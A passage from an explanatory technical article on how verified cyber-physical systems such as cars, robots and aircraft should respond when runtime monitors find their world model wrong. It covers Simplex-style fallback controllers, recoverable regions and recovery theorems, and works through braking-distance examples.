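# What a verified system should do when its world model is found to be wrong

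## What a model alarm says and what a fallback has to do

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a computer-controlled machine will never enter a dangerous state, for example that a robot will not hit a wall or that two aircraft will not collide. The proof is about a world model, which is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, and it applies to the real machine only while that model is correct. Some systems therefore include a monitor, a program that checks whether the sensor readings are consistent with the world model. When they are not, the monitor raises an invalidation alarm, and some other action or controller, called the fallback, has to take over. Choosing the fallback is a separate and difficult design problem, because the fallback may need the model or sensors that have just failed.

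### The control loop and the conditional proof

A machine of this kind works in a loop. Its sensors take measurements, such as a camera image or a wheel speed, and an estimator turns them into a state, which describes where the machine is, how fast it is moving and what lies ahead. A controller chooses an action, actuators such as brakes and motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. Engineers call this combination of computing and physical processes a cyber-physical system. Its world model describes how the state changes after each action, how far off the measurements may be, and how other people and vehicles may behave. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems that come with proofs of safety, combines the world model with a specification, which defines what counts as safe, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification within that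 model. The model need not be complete, but it should include every effect relevant to the specification, and its simplifications should be conservative.

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its computer takes 0.5 s to react, during which the car travels 10 m. The brakes then slow it at an assumed 6 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 400/12 = 33.3 m, so the car needs 43.3 m in all. If the controller begins this sequence while the gap is at least 43.3 m, the car will not hit the obstacle, provided the delay is at most 0.5 s, the brakes deliver 6 m/s², the measured speed and gap are correct, and the obstacle stays where it is.

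Safety proofs for real systems have the same form. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, write it as A → [α\*]S. A is the set of assumptions about the starting state, α is one round of control and motion, the star means any number of repetitions, and S is the safety condition. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". In their example, a pilot may fly straight on or enter a circular waiting pattern, while an intruding aircraft flies straight. Both keep a constant speed, and S requires the distance between them to stay above zero. Because α includes a model of the physics as well as the controller, the formula covers all runs of the model but not the flights of actual aircraft.

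Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, spell out the missing step:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The model m, with the data x behind it, has the proved property Ĝ. The assumptions A hold for the whole configuration u, which pairs the model and data with the real system w in its environment e. G, the property people want the real system to have, follows only from Ĝ and A together. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a proof about a bouncing ball. If the file is renamed from "bouncing-ball" to "car", the theorem prover still accepts the proof, but this doesn't make any car safer.

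### What an alarm establishes

The bouncing ball also shows that an alarm does not necessarily mean the system is unsafe. Platzer proves that a ball dropped from height H stays between the floor and H, assuming it loses no speed when it bounces. The matching monitor requires the upward speed after a bounce to equal the downward speed before it. Every real ball violates this requirement because it loses energy, but losing energy also makes it easier for the ball to stay below H. The alarm is correct that the model is wrong, even though the ball is safe. If someone strikes the ball with a paddle as it lands, the monitor raises the same alarm, but the ball may well fly above H.

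The proof shows that if its assumptions hold, the car stops in time. An alarm means the assumptions do not hold, so nothing follows from the proof about whether the car stops. Gopinath (2026) writes in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that the implication remains proved when the world changes, but nobody is entitled to apply it any longer. According to Mitsch and Platzer, a collision becomes possible at that point, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely.

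Statistical monitors have the same limit. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitor a barrier certificate, which is a function of the system's state. The function is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region and should not rise on average as the system runs. If it meets these conditions, its starting value bounds the chance of ever leaving the safe region. The monitor raises an alarm when the function has drifted upwards too persistently for chance to explain. They say explicitly that an alarm means the certificate has lost statistical support, not that the system is about to become unsafe.

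An alarm also does not show what is true instead. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) treats the world model as a hypothesis that the monitor bets against. In its example, a robot moves along a row of cells, and the model puts the chance that a step succeeds between 65 and 85 percent. The model omits a wind blowing to the right, which makes steps to the right succeed 95 percent of the time. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets all of it on each step to the right. The money is multiplied by 1.1 if the step succeeds and by 0.4 if the robot slips. Under the model, the average return is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the money should not grow. With the wind, it is 1.065. The alarm sounds when the money reaches a threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. For a level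 of 5 percent, the threshold is 20.

With that one fixed bet, a robot that keeps heading right would typically need about 67 steps to trip the alarm, though better-chosen bets would trip it sooner. The engineer then learns that the success rate lies outside the modelled range, but learns nothing about wind. Control engineers use the term "falsification" for refuting a model in this way. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) explains that measurements can refute a model but can never prove one true.

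The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that an assumption holds, and treating it as proof is unsound unless someone has shown that the monitor would catch every violation. Gopinath proposes that a monitor classify each assumption as established, violated or unknown, with unknown covering cases where the evidence is stale, missing or ambiguous.

### Four sources of an alarm

A fallback has to work with whatever the alarm has left intact, and that depends on what went wrong.

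A sensor or perception fault corrupts the car's picture of the world. The car still needs 43.3 m to stop, but it no longer has a reliable measure of the distance available. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) by root cause. Fitting several kinds of sensor helps only where their faults do not share a cause, and one of the categories covers faults that arise when several causes interact. Perception software can also fail while the camera works perfectly. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Designers often leave such conditions unstated, and a monitor built from a list of stated assumptions will miss them. Li and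 colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and only 8.5 percent of the labels they attached concerned sensing and perception, against 53.8 percent for modelling.

When the dynamics change instead, the measurements remain usable but the model's predictions become wrong. The car sees the obstacle and measures the gap correctly, but the road is slippery or the brakes are worn, so the 6 m/s² figure is wrong. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose actuators degrade slowly until the predictions of its learned dynamics model become "dangerously inaccurate". Each control usually still acts in the same direction. Braking still slows the car, but the model can no longer predict by how much.

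When other agents behave outside the assumptions, the machine can still rely on its sensors and the model of its own physics, but not on its forecast of what the others will do. For example, an obstacle may turn out to be a lorry that starts to reverse, or an intruding aircraft may turn instead of flying straight. The machine can still compute where it could stop, but it needs more room because it has to allow for a wider range of behaviour by the others.

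An event for which the model has no variable is the hardest to handle. The braking formula contains a speed, a delay, a deceleration and a gap, and none of them can represent the depth of water on the road. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) lists real cases in which the meaning of a situation mattered more than its geometry: robotaxis interfered with active fire scenes, and an automated vehicle passed a school bus with its stop signal showing. Every measurement may be correct in such a scene, and if all the modelled quantities look normal, there may be no alarm. Nobody has analysed how the event affects the rest of the model, so nobody can say with confidence which parts are still usable.

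In practice these sources are easy to confuse. Suppose the car brakes and its instruments show a deceleration of 3 m/s² when the model requires 6. Either the road is slippery, and the car should rely on its sensors but not its brakes, or the speed sensor is faulty, and it should do the opposite. Until the cause is known, a prudent fallback has to be safe in both cases.

### The possible responses

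The mildest response is to carry on with tighter limits. At 10 m/s the example car would need 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m to stop, less than a third of the original distance, so lower speed gives a large margin against many kinds of error, but not all. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, a US operator of driverless cars, slowed at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, then drove in and was swept away. Nobody was hurt. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross. The car had detected the hazard, but slowing without stopping was the wrong response.

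A system can also switch from its high-performance controller to a simpler one, verified for a wider range of conditions. It can stop, which is the fail-safe action that *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives for a robot whose behaviour departs from its model. It can also hand control to a person. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed how developers handle violations and errors at runtime. Notifying a human operator was the most common response at 30 percent, ahead of handing the operator control at 20 percent and autonomous action at 16 percent. A system that notifies an operator still needs a fallback, because something must control the machine while the operator reads the notification.

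The last option applies to many machines at once. If one car's model is wrong about floods, so is the model in every other car that runs the same software. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), that on the day of the San Antonio incident it began to keep its fleet away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. A company can go further and withdraw the fleet. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that the company took its cars off freeways in all its markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations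 of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that freeway driving had been available in five of the company's 13 operating areas. Fleet measures take hours or days, so they can prevent later incidents but can't help a car that is already in floodwater.

### Three demands on any fallback

Any response a designer chooses must be possible from the state the machine is in when the alarm sounds. With only 40 m of clear road, the example car can no longer stop before the obstacle, even if its brakes deliver the assumed 6 m/s². *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which it can set down safely only if there is a suitable surface nearby and a way to reach it. A verified controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it is proved to keep the system safe.

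In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) took 66 failed runs of a simulated robot arm, restored saved moments from each, and tried again many times from those moments. When the arm simply carried on, 14 of the 66 runs contained a moment from which its estimated chance of success was at least one half. When it could also use a scripted manoeuvre (freeze, let go if necessary, back off, resume), the number rose to 34. Under other test conditions, the script made recovery less likely. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the fallback, and a poor choice of fallback can cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

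The fallback must also act in the time left. With a gap of 50 m, the example car has 6.7 m to spare, which it covers in a third of a second at 20 m/s, so an alarm that takes half a second comes too late. In one of the failed robot runs, the robot could still have succeeded at step 48 but no longer could by step 56, although the run went on until step 220. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that designers specify the signal, the threshold, the required response and its deadline for every assumption they monitor.

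Some alarms leave more time to respond than others. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish a control violation, a proposed action that the verified model does not permit, from a model violation, physical behaviour that the model does not permit. A monitor can catch a bad action before it reaches the actuators and substitute a safe one, but it can detect a model violation only after it has occurred. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem guarantees recovery from a model violation if the fallback steps in at the moment the violation begins, but in the physical world there is "no way of reverting time" to that moment. Gopinath concludes that periodic checking cannot protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action.

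Finally, the fallback must rest on assumptions that the alarm has not undermined. Gopinath writes that its guarantee cannot rely "without qualification" on the premise whose failure triggered the switch. The other two requirements depend on this one, because designers also calculate reach and time from a model. Both the 43.3 m and the third of a second were calculated for brakes that deliver 6 m/s². If the alarm sounded because the wheels were slipping, that braking figure is wrong, and the calculations no longer show that the emergency stop is reachable or timely.

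## Switching to a verified baseline controller

In the Simplex architecture, a long-established fallback design, a simple, verified controller can take over from a high-performance one. Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and others developed it in papers and technical reports between 1998 and 2001. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp et al., 2025) states that its original purpose was to let engineers safely upgrade a running control system.

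*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) argues for protecting complex software with simple software. It questions the belief, then held by many engineers, that building software in several different versions makes it robust. The protection works by forward recovery, in which the system moves on to a safe state instead of returning to an earlier one, which a moving car could not do.

### The three components and the switching rule

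The advanced controller runs the machine in normal operation. It may be a neural network or any other program too complex to verify. The baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe when it takes over in any state in the recoverable region. A third program, the decision module, chooses many times a second which of the two controls the actuators. Engineers must verify this program too.

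The two controllers need not do the same job. A car's baseline controller may only brake, while the advanced controller finds a route through a city. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the advanced controller proposes actions that take effect only if the decision module allows them. The difference between the controllers also protects the system because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies of one program share its design faults.

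To define the recoverable region formally, write φ(t, x) for the state of the machine t seconds after the baseline controller takes over in state x. A set R of states is a recoverable region if it contains no unsafe state and

x ∈ R ⇒ φ(t, x) ∈ R for every t ≥ 0.

Such a set is invariant under the baseline controller, meaning that the machine never leaves it while that controller is in charge. If the model includes disturbances such as wind, this must hold for all of them. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) sets no time limit in its definition, because nobody can say in general how long the baseline controller needs to overcome the machine's momentum. An invariant set therefore guarantees safety but not a quick recovery. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026)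 criticizes existing backup controller designs for setting no real-time deadline for correcting the machine's course.

In the version by Yang and colleagues, the decision module repeats these steps once every decision period:

1. It reads the current state and the action that the advanced controller proposes.
2. It computes every state the machine could pass through during the next period under that action, and every state it could be in at the end.
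3. If none of the states on the way is unsafe and all the end states lie in R, the advanced controller keeps control.
4. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over at once.

If the proposed action is not available to the module, it has to allow for every action the advanced controller could take. To prove that this works, suppose the machine starts in R. Each time the test in step 3 succeeds, the machine will be in R again at the next reading. When the test fails, the machine is still in R, and the baseline controller can keep it safe from there. The proof holds no matter what the advanced controller proposes.

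For the example car, with its 0.5 s reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², the recoverable region contains every state in which the gap is at least 0.5v + v²/12, or 43.3 m at 20 m/s. Suppose the decision module checks every 0.1 s and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car covers 2.01 m before the next check and reaches 20.2 m/s. From that speed it needs 10.1 m for the reaction and 34.0 m for braking. The baseline controller must therefore take over once the gap falls below

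2.01 + 10.1 + 34.0 = 46.1 m.

With a 45 m gap, the car could still stop if it began the braking sequence immediately. But if the module let the advanced controller accelerate for another 0.1 s, the gap would shrink to 43.0 m and the car would need 44.1 m to stop.

The extra distance depends on how often the module checks and how much information it has. With a check every 0.5 s, the system would have to switch at 57.5 m. With a check every 0.1 s and a proposed action that holds the speed constant, 45.3 m would be enough.

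A designer could also correct the advanced controller's commands instead of replacing them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the options. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps a command safe, but near the edge of the safe set it may turn on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. Blending the two controllers' commands is smoother but hard to verify, because the commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands steers into the post.

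The guarantee of a Simplex system depends on a model of how the machine behaves under the baseline controller for all future time and a model of how it responds to any command during a single period. Yang and colleagues also assume reliable hardware and state that Simplex is not intended to tolerate hardware failures.

### Computing the recoverable region

The braking formula gives the region for the car, but most machines need more elaborate methods. The earliest applies to linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and control inputs. Engineers look for a matrix P such that the baseline controller always decreases the quantity xᵀPx, a kind of energy. The states with xᵀPx ≤ 1 then form an ellipsoid that the machine cannot leave. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) cites a 1999 result by Seto and Sha for checking that the ellipsoid is safe.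 If the limits on the state have the form aᵢᵀx ≤ 1, every state in the ellipsoid satisfies them exactly when aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ ≤ 1 for every i. A computer can search efficiently for the largest such ellipsoid, but the true recoverable region may have a quite different shape.

Yang and colleagues use barrier certificates, which also work for some nonlinear systems. The statistical monitor by Cao and colleagues used a certificate that bounds a probability. The kind used here gives certainty within the model. It is a function B of the state that must satisfy four conditions:

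- B is above zero in every unsafe state.
- B is at or below zero in every starting state.
- B never increases while the baseline controller is in charge.
- A sudden change of mode cannot take B from zero or below to above zero.

Without the reaction delay, B = v²/12 − g is a certificate for the braking car, where v is the car's speed and g is the gap to the obstacle. If the car has run into the obstacle, g is negative and B is positive. While the brakes deliver 6 m/s², v²/12 and g both fall at the rate v, so B stays constant. If B is at or below zero when braking begins, it stays there and the car stops in time. If the brakes delivered only 5 m/s², B would rise and the certificate would be invalid.

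The condition about modes matters in one of their case studies, a water tank with a pump. One more unit of water pours in as the pump shuts down. The model represents this as an instantaneous jump in the water level, so a certificate that covered only gradual filling would not account for it.

Finding B is the hard part. Yang and colleagues start with a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown. An optimisation program then searches for coefficients that turn each condition into a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The program sometimes returns wrong answers for numerical reasons, so they check the result with a separate solver. The method requires polynomial equations and some expertise in choosing the settings. They cite an industrial system with 10 state variables as an example of a large application.

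Reachability analysis is more widely applicable. It starts from a set of states and computes, step by step, every state the machine could reach. The number of regions to explore tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The program also rounds the set outwards to avoid missing any reachable state, and the surplus accumulates. Eventually the computed set may include unsafe states that the machine would never reach, or keep growing so that the calculation never settles. Yang and colleagues therefore use the certificate for the unlimited future and reachability only for the next decision period, when little surplus can build up. The online calculation must finish within that period, and they cite an algorithm that performed this kind of calculation for a system with 30 state variables.

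A verified region that is too small is safe, but it makes the system switch unnecessarily. Several designs reduce unnecessary switching by doing some of the analysis during operation. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combined offline analysis with online reachability and more than doubled the verified region for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must balance upright. The calculation ran in real time on small embedded processors.

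Maderbacher and colleagues let the known region grow with experience. When the advanced controller is about to leave this region, the baseline controller takes over. The software then tries to prove that the baseline controller would also have been safe from the state just outside. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state to the region so that it will not cause another switch. If the proof fails, the software looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. The researchers tested the method on a simulated car on a race track. They also criticise the many Simplex papers that assume a verified baseline controller and a correct switching rule, since all the guarantees are lost without that verification.

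Jäger and colleagues go further by using several baseline controllers. At design time they compute a safe region for each one under different conditions, and at runtime the decision module assembles the region that applies to the current conditions, such as the curvature of the path ahead. It can also switch between baseline controllers to recover faster. On a wheeled robot that follows a path, the decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The system shielded a controller trained to imitate demonstrations and remained safe when the researchers injected faults.

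### CESAR: deriving the permitted actions

Engineers can usually list a machine's actions, but working out exactly when each one is safe is much harder. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that automates this step. The engineer writes down the equations of motion, the actions and the safety condition. The program then fills in what the engineer left blank, which is the recoverable region and the guard on each action (the condition under which the controller may choose it).

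One of their examples is a train that must not pass a point e on the track. The train is at position p with speed v. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and its controller acts at least once every T seconds. CESAR finds that the train can be kept safe if e − p > v²/2B. It permits braking at any time, and acceleration only if

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

This is the switching rule for the example car without its reaction delay. With the car's numbers it gives 36.0 m, and the delay adds the remaining 10.1 m.

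CESAR obtains such formulas by treating control as a game. The controller chooses the actions, and an opponent chooses the length of each control cycle, up to T. The ideal region contains every state from which the controller can win, but the game has no final round, so the program cannot find this region by working through every round. It therefore limits the controller to a fallback that picks one action and keeps to it forever. For the train, that action is braking. If one action is not enough, the fallback may change actions a fixed number of times before settling on the last. This limited controller can win from fewer states, so the resulting region may be smaller than the ideal one, but it is still safe.

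For example, a robot moves at constant speed through a corridor with a corner and can only go left or down. A fallback with a single action covers only the vertical part of the corridor, where the robot can go down forever. A fallback that can change action once also covers the horizontal part before the corner, because the robot can go left and then turn down. This works only if the robot travels less than the width of the corridor in one control cycle. Otherwise, it might pass the opening before it can turn.

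Kabra and colleagues tried CESAR on eight problems. It solved each in 14 to 49 seconds, and a theorem prover confirmed all eight solutions. Six were the best possible: no larger region and no looser guards would have been safe. The algebra requires far more computation as problems grow, which limits the method to fairly small models.

The guarantee holds only for the equations of motion that the engineer supplies. An advantage over numerical methods is that quantities such as the braking deceleration B stay symbolic. If a mechanic finds that the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the engineer can substitute that value, and the existing proof covers the new switching distance.

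### Black-Box Simplex: checking each plan as it comes

Some useful baseline controllers are too complex to verify in advance, for instance because they solve an optimisation problem at every step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use such controllers by checking their plans while the machine is running. In each period, the advanced controller proposes one command and the baseline controller adds a plan for what to do afterwards. The plan must end with a command that is safe to repeat forever. For the example car, the full sequence could be to accelerate for 0.1 s, then brake to a standstill and stay there.

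The decision module simulates the whole sequence of commands. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed. As long as the machine starts with a safe sequence, it always has one available. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system then stays safe whatever the two controllers produce.

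A module that rejected every new sequence would also be safe, so a second theorem covers performance. It applies to an advanced controller that never proposes a command from which recovery is impossible. If the baseline controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence, then the advanced controller keeps control throughout.

In their first case study, simulated robots start on a circle and must reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With seven robots, the baseline controller produced an unsafe plan at step 11. The module rejected it, and the stored sequence brought all the robots out safely. In a harder test with 12 robots, the module rejected 10 plans. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units to each other. These runs assumed exact knowledge of positions and motion. When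 Mehmood and colleagues allowed for noisy sensors or small disturbances to the motion of seven robots, the module had to compute sets of possible positions instead of single paths. Computing these sets took about 2 milliseconds or less.

In the second case study, simulated F-16 fighter aircraft fly towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller consists of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed for encounters between two aircraft, and the networks are an imperfect compression of it. Mehmood and colleagues required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 ft apart, three times the 500 ft that defines a near mid-air collision.

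| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe. The smaller distance under Black-Box Simplex was an advantage because it let the aircraft stay closer to their intended straight paths. When there were 15 aircraft, they flew in a kind of roundabout that nobody had programmed.

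The guarantee holds only for the model that the decision module simulates. The F-16 tests used the same equations to check the plans and to simulate the flight, so a margin of half a foot was enough. Real aircraft would deviate from the simulation, so designers would have to require more separation. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model, but they do not consider this a heavy burden because conventional offline proofs need one too.

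Simulation speed also limits how far ahead the system can predict. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, so a single processor handling 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds ahead in each two-second decision period.

### RSimplex: switching when the dynamics change

In all the designs so far, the baseline controller takes over when the machine is about to leave a region or when a plan fails a check. None of them switches because the world model has become wrong. Wang and colleagues add this in RSimplex, which is meant for damage that changes how the machine moves. They describe the machine by

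ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where x is the state, u is the command, and A and B are known matrices. The unknown term f stands for everything the linear model leaves out. It is small in normal operation and grows when something breaks. If a wheel of a cart is damaged, for example, f includes the extra friction.

The monitor estimates f from the difference between the machine's actual motion and the motion that Ax + Bu predicts, and filters out rapid fluctuations. RSimplex switches if the estimate exceeds the largest value that normal operation could produce, or if the state is about to leave the safe region. The estimate doesn't depend on whether the advanced controller's commands are sensible, so the monitor can detect physical damage even while the software is malfunctioning.

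An ordinary baseline controller might be unsafe for the damaged machine. RSimplex therefore uses a robust one, which estimates f and adjusts its commands to cancel most of it. Wang and colleagues prove that the real state then stays within a distance ε of the path that an ideal, undamaged machine would take. To leave room for this error, they shrink the ideal machine's ellipsoid by ε on all sides and use what remains as the switching region. The more damage the design has to tolerate, the smaller this region becomes, and it may vanish. Likewise, if the example car's baseline controller had to be safe for any deceleration between 3 and 6 m/s², it would have to take over at 80.1 m instead of 46.1 m.

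Wang and colleagues simulated the pitching motion of an aircraft and introduced a failure that roughly tripled the disturbances. In 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times, the monitor detected 99.9 percent of the failures within 0.2 seconds. It missed a failure in which the disturbance oscillated 150 times a second, because the filter removed most of the signal. The region-based rule would still catch such a failure if the aircraft began to drift, but the aircraft would take much longer to settle. That rule also handled a software failure that the monitor could not detect. The advanced controller began sending random commands at 0.25 seconds, and the robust controller took over at 0.56 seconds.

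This guarantee covers the linear model combined with any f within certain bounds. The designers must know those bounds in advance, although the bounds describe failures that have not happened yet. Wang and colleagues also assume that failures do not follow one another too quickly and that no sensor or actuator fails. The sensor assumption is particularly important because the monitor and the robust controller both use the measured state. If a speed sensor drifted, the monitor could treat the error as a change in the dynamics and switch to a controller that relies on the same faulty reading.

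## How a fallback can depend on the model that failed

The Simplex architecture protects a machine from bad decisions by its advanced controller, provided the world model is correct. An invalidation alarm means the model is wrong, even though both controllers may be working exactly as designed. The baseline controller's proof assumes the same model, so it no longer applies if the machine switches to that controller after an alarm.

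Researchers in the field acknowledge this limit. In *SL1-Simplex* (2020), which Lui Sha co-wrote, Mao, Gu and colleagues describe the core idea of Simplex as tolerating failures of control software. They add that a car behaves so differently on asphalt and on snow that no single model built in advance can cover both. Newer theory often leaves the problem out. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a bound on the risk from an unverified program that proposes actions, but assumes the designers have already established that the fallback is safe.

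### Two recovery theorems

Mitsch and Platzer work out exactly what a fallback can recover from. Their safety proofs use an invariant J, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every round of control and motion, and implies safety. For the example car, ignoring its reaction delay, J is the condition that the gap is at least v²/12. In each round, the controller chooses an action u from those the verified control model permits, and the machine then moves according to x′ = f(x, u).

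Under one definition, a fallback β is any program that chooses only actions the verified control model permits. Such a fallback depends on the model because the model determines which actions count as safe.

The first theorem concerns control violations. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the example of a car whose controller sets its velocity directly and must keep its position p above zero. If the controller acts every T seconds, the monitor accepts a proposed velocity v⁺ only if p + Tv⁺ > 0. Suppose p is 4 m and T is 0.5 s. A proposal to drive towards zero at 10 m/s fails, since 4 − 5 = −1. The fallback can substitute 6 m/s, which leaves the car at 1 m. This works because the car never carried out the rejected proposal, so it is still at 4 m when the fallback acts.

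In symbols, let ω be the state before the bad proposal, μ̃ the state after the fallback has chosen an action instead, and ν any state that the machine can then reach. The theorem is

ω ∈ J, (ω, μ̃) ∈ β, (μ̃, ν) ∈ [x′ = f(x, u)] ⇒ ν ∈ J.

J is still true after the machine moves if it was true before the proposal, the fallback chose its action from that same state, and the machine moved as the model describes. This follows because a permitted action followed by modelled motion is an ordinary round of the model, and every such round preserves J.

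The second theorem concerns model violations. The machine passes from ω to μ and the monitor finds nothing wrong, so J is true in μ. It then passes from μ to ν in a way that the model cannot explain. The theorem is

μ ∈ J, (μ, μ̃) ∈ β, (μ̃, ν̃) ∈ [x′ = f(x, u)] ⇒ ν̃ ∈ J.

The mathematics is the same, but the fallback starts from μ, the state before the action, and the machine is already in the next state, ν, when the alarm sounds. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a controller monitor as a function of a state and an action, and a model monitor as a function of a state, an action and the next state. No monitor could have raised the alarm earlier, because the computer cannot evaluate the model monitor until the next state exists.

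The state ν̃ is therefore one that the machine would have reached if the fallback had acted earlier and the model had been correct from then on. For example, suppose a car has just begun to brake at 20 m/s with a gap of 33.3 m, so J is only just true. The model predicts that after 0.1 s the speed will be 19.4 m/s and the gap 31.4 m, which is just enough to satisfy J. But the road is slippery and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², so the car is travelling at 19.8 m/s with 31.3 m left, and J requires 32.7 m. Returning to the earlier state would not help, because the action permitted there is to brake at 6 m/s², which is impossible on this road.

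The guarantee still holds after a model violation if J is still true in the machine's actual state and the machine behaves as modelled from then on. A car with some distance to spare can meet both conditions. Each metre of braking at 2 m/s² instead of 6 uses two thirds of a metre of margin, so the example car, with 6.7 m to spare at a gap of 50 m, can brake across a 10 m patch of ice and still stop in time. But neither the alarm nor the theorem indicates where the ice ends.

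### Braking on a slippery road

Now suppose that the whole road is slippery, and the car begins its stop at 43.3 m as the original model prescribes. It travels 10 m during the reaction time and brakes over the remaining 33.3 m. It reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 2 × 33.3) = 16.3 m/s,

or 59 km/h. To stop at 2 m/s² it would have needed 10 + 100 = 110 m. To stop within 43.3 m, it would have had to be travelling at no more than 12.2 m/s when the sequence began.

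A car travelling at speed v that starts braking at the last moment allowed by an assumed deceleration b, but achieves only a, hits the obstacle at v√(1 − a/b). Because of the square root, even a small shortfall in braking leaves the car with a substantial part of its speed. If a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 5.4 m/s² instead of 6, a shortfall of 10 percent, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

Raising an alarm and switching to the baseline controller would not prevent the crash. If the monitor detects low friction by comparing actual deceleration with expected deceleration, it has nothing to compare until the car brakes. By then the car is already braking, which is what the baseline controller would make it do.

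The decision module relies on the same wrong assumption, that the car can brake at 6 m/s², so it leaves the advanced controller in charge until the gap falls to 46.1 m. On the slippery road, the car can no longer stop in time once the gap is below 110 m. The module therefore keeps accepting the advanced controller's commands for about 3.2 seconds after the baseline controller has lost the ability to prevent a collision. The rule's small allowance for the time between checks hardly helps, because braking that starts at 46.1 m still ends in a collision at 16.0 m/s.

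### Faulty controllers that pass the proof

A safety proof can guarantee less than it seems to, even before anything in the world changes. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples in the logic that Mitsch and Platzer use. In both, a car must stop for a stationary obstacle. In each round, the environment sets the obstacle's position, the ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, a safety controller accepts the request or brakes hard, and the car moves for up to T seconds. The safety controller is faulty in both examples, yet a theorem prover accepted the proof that the car never passes the obstacle.

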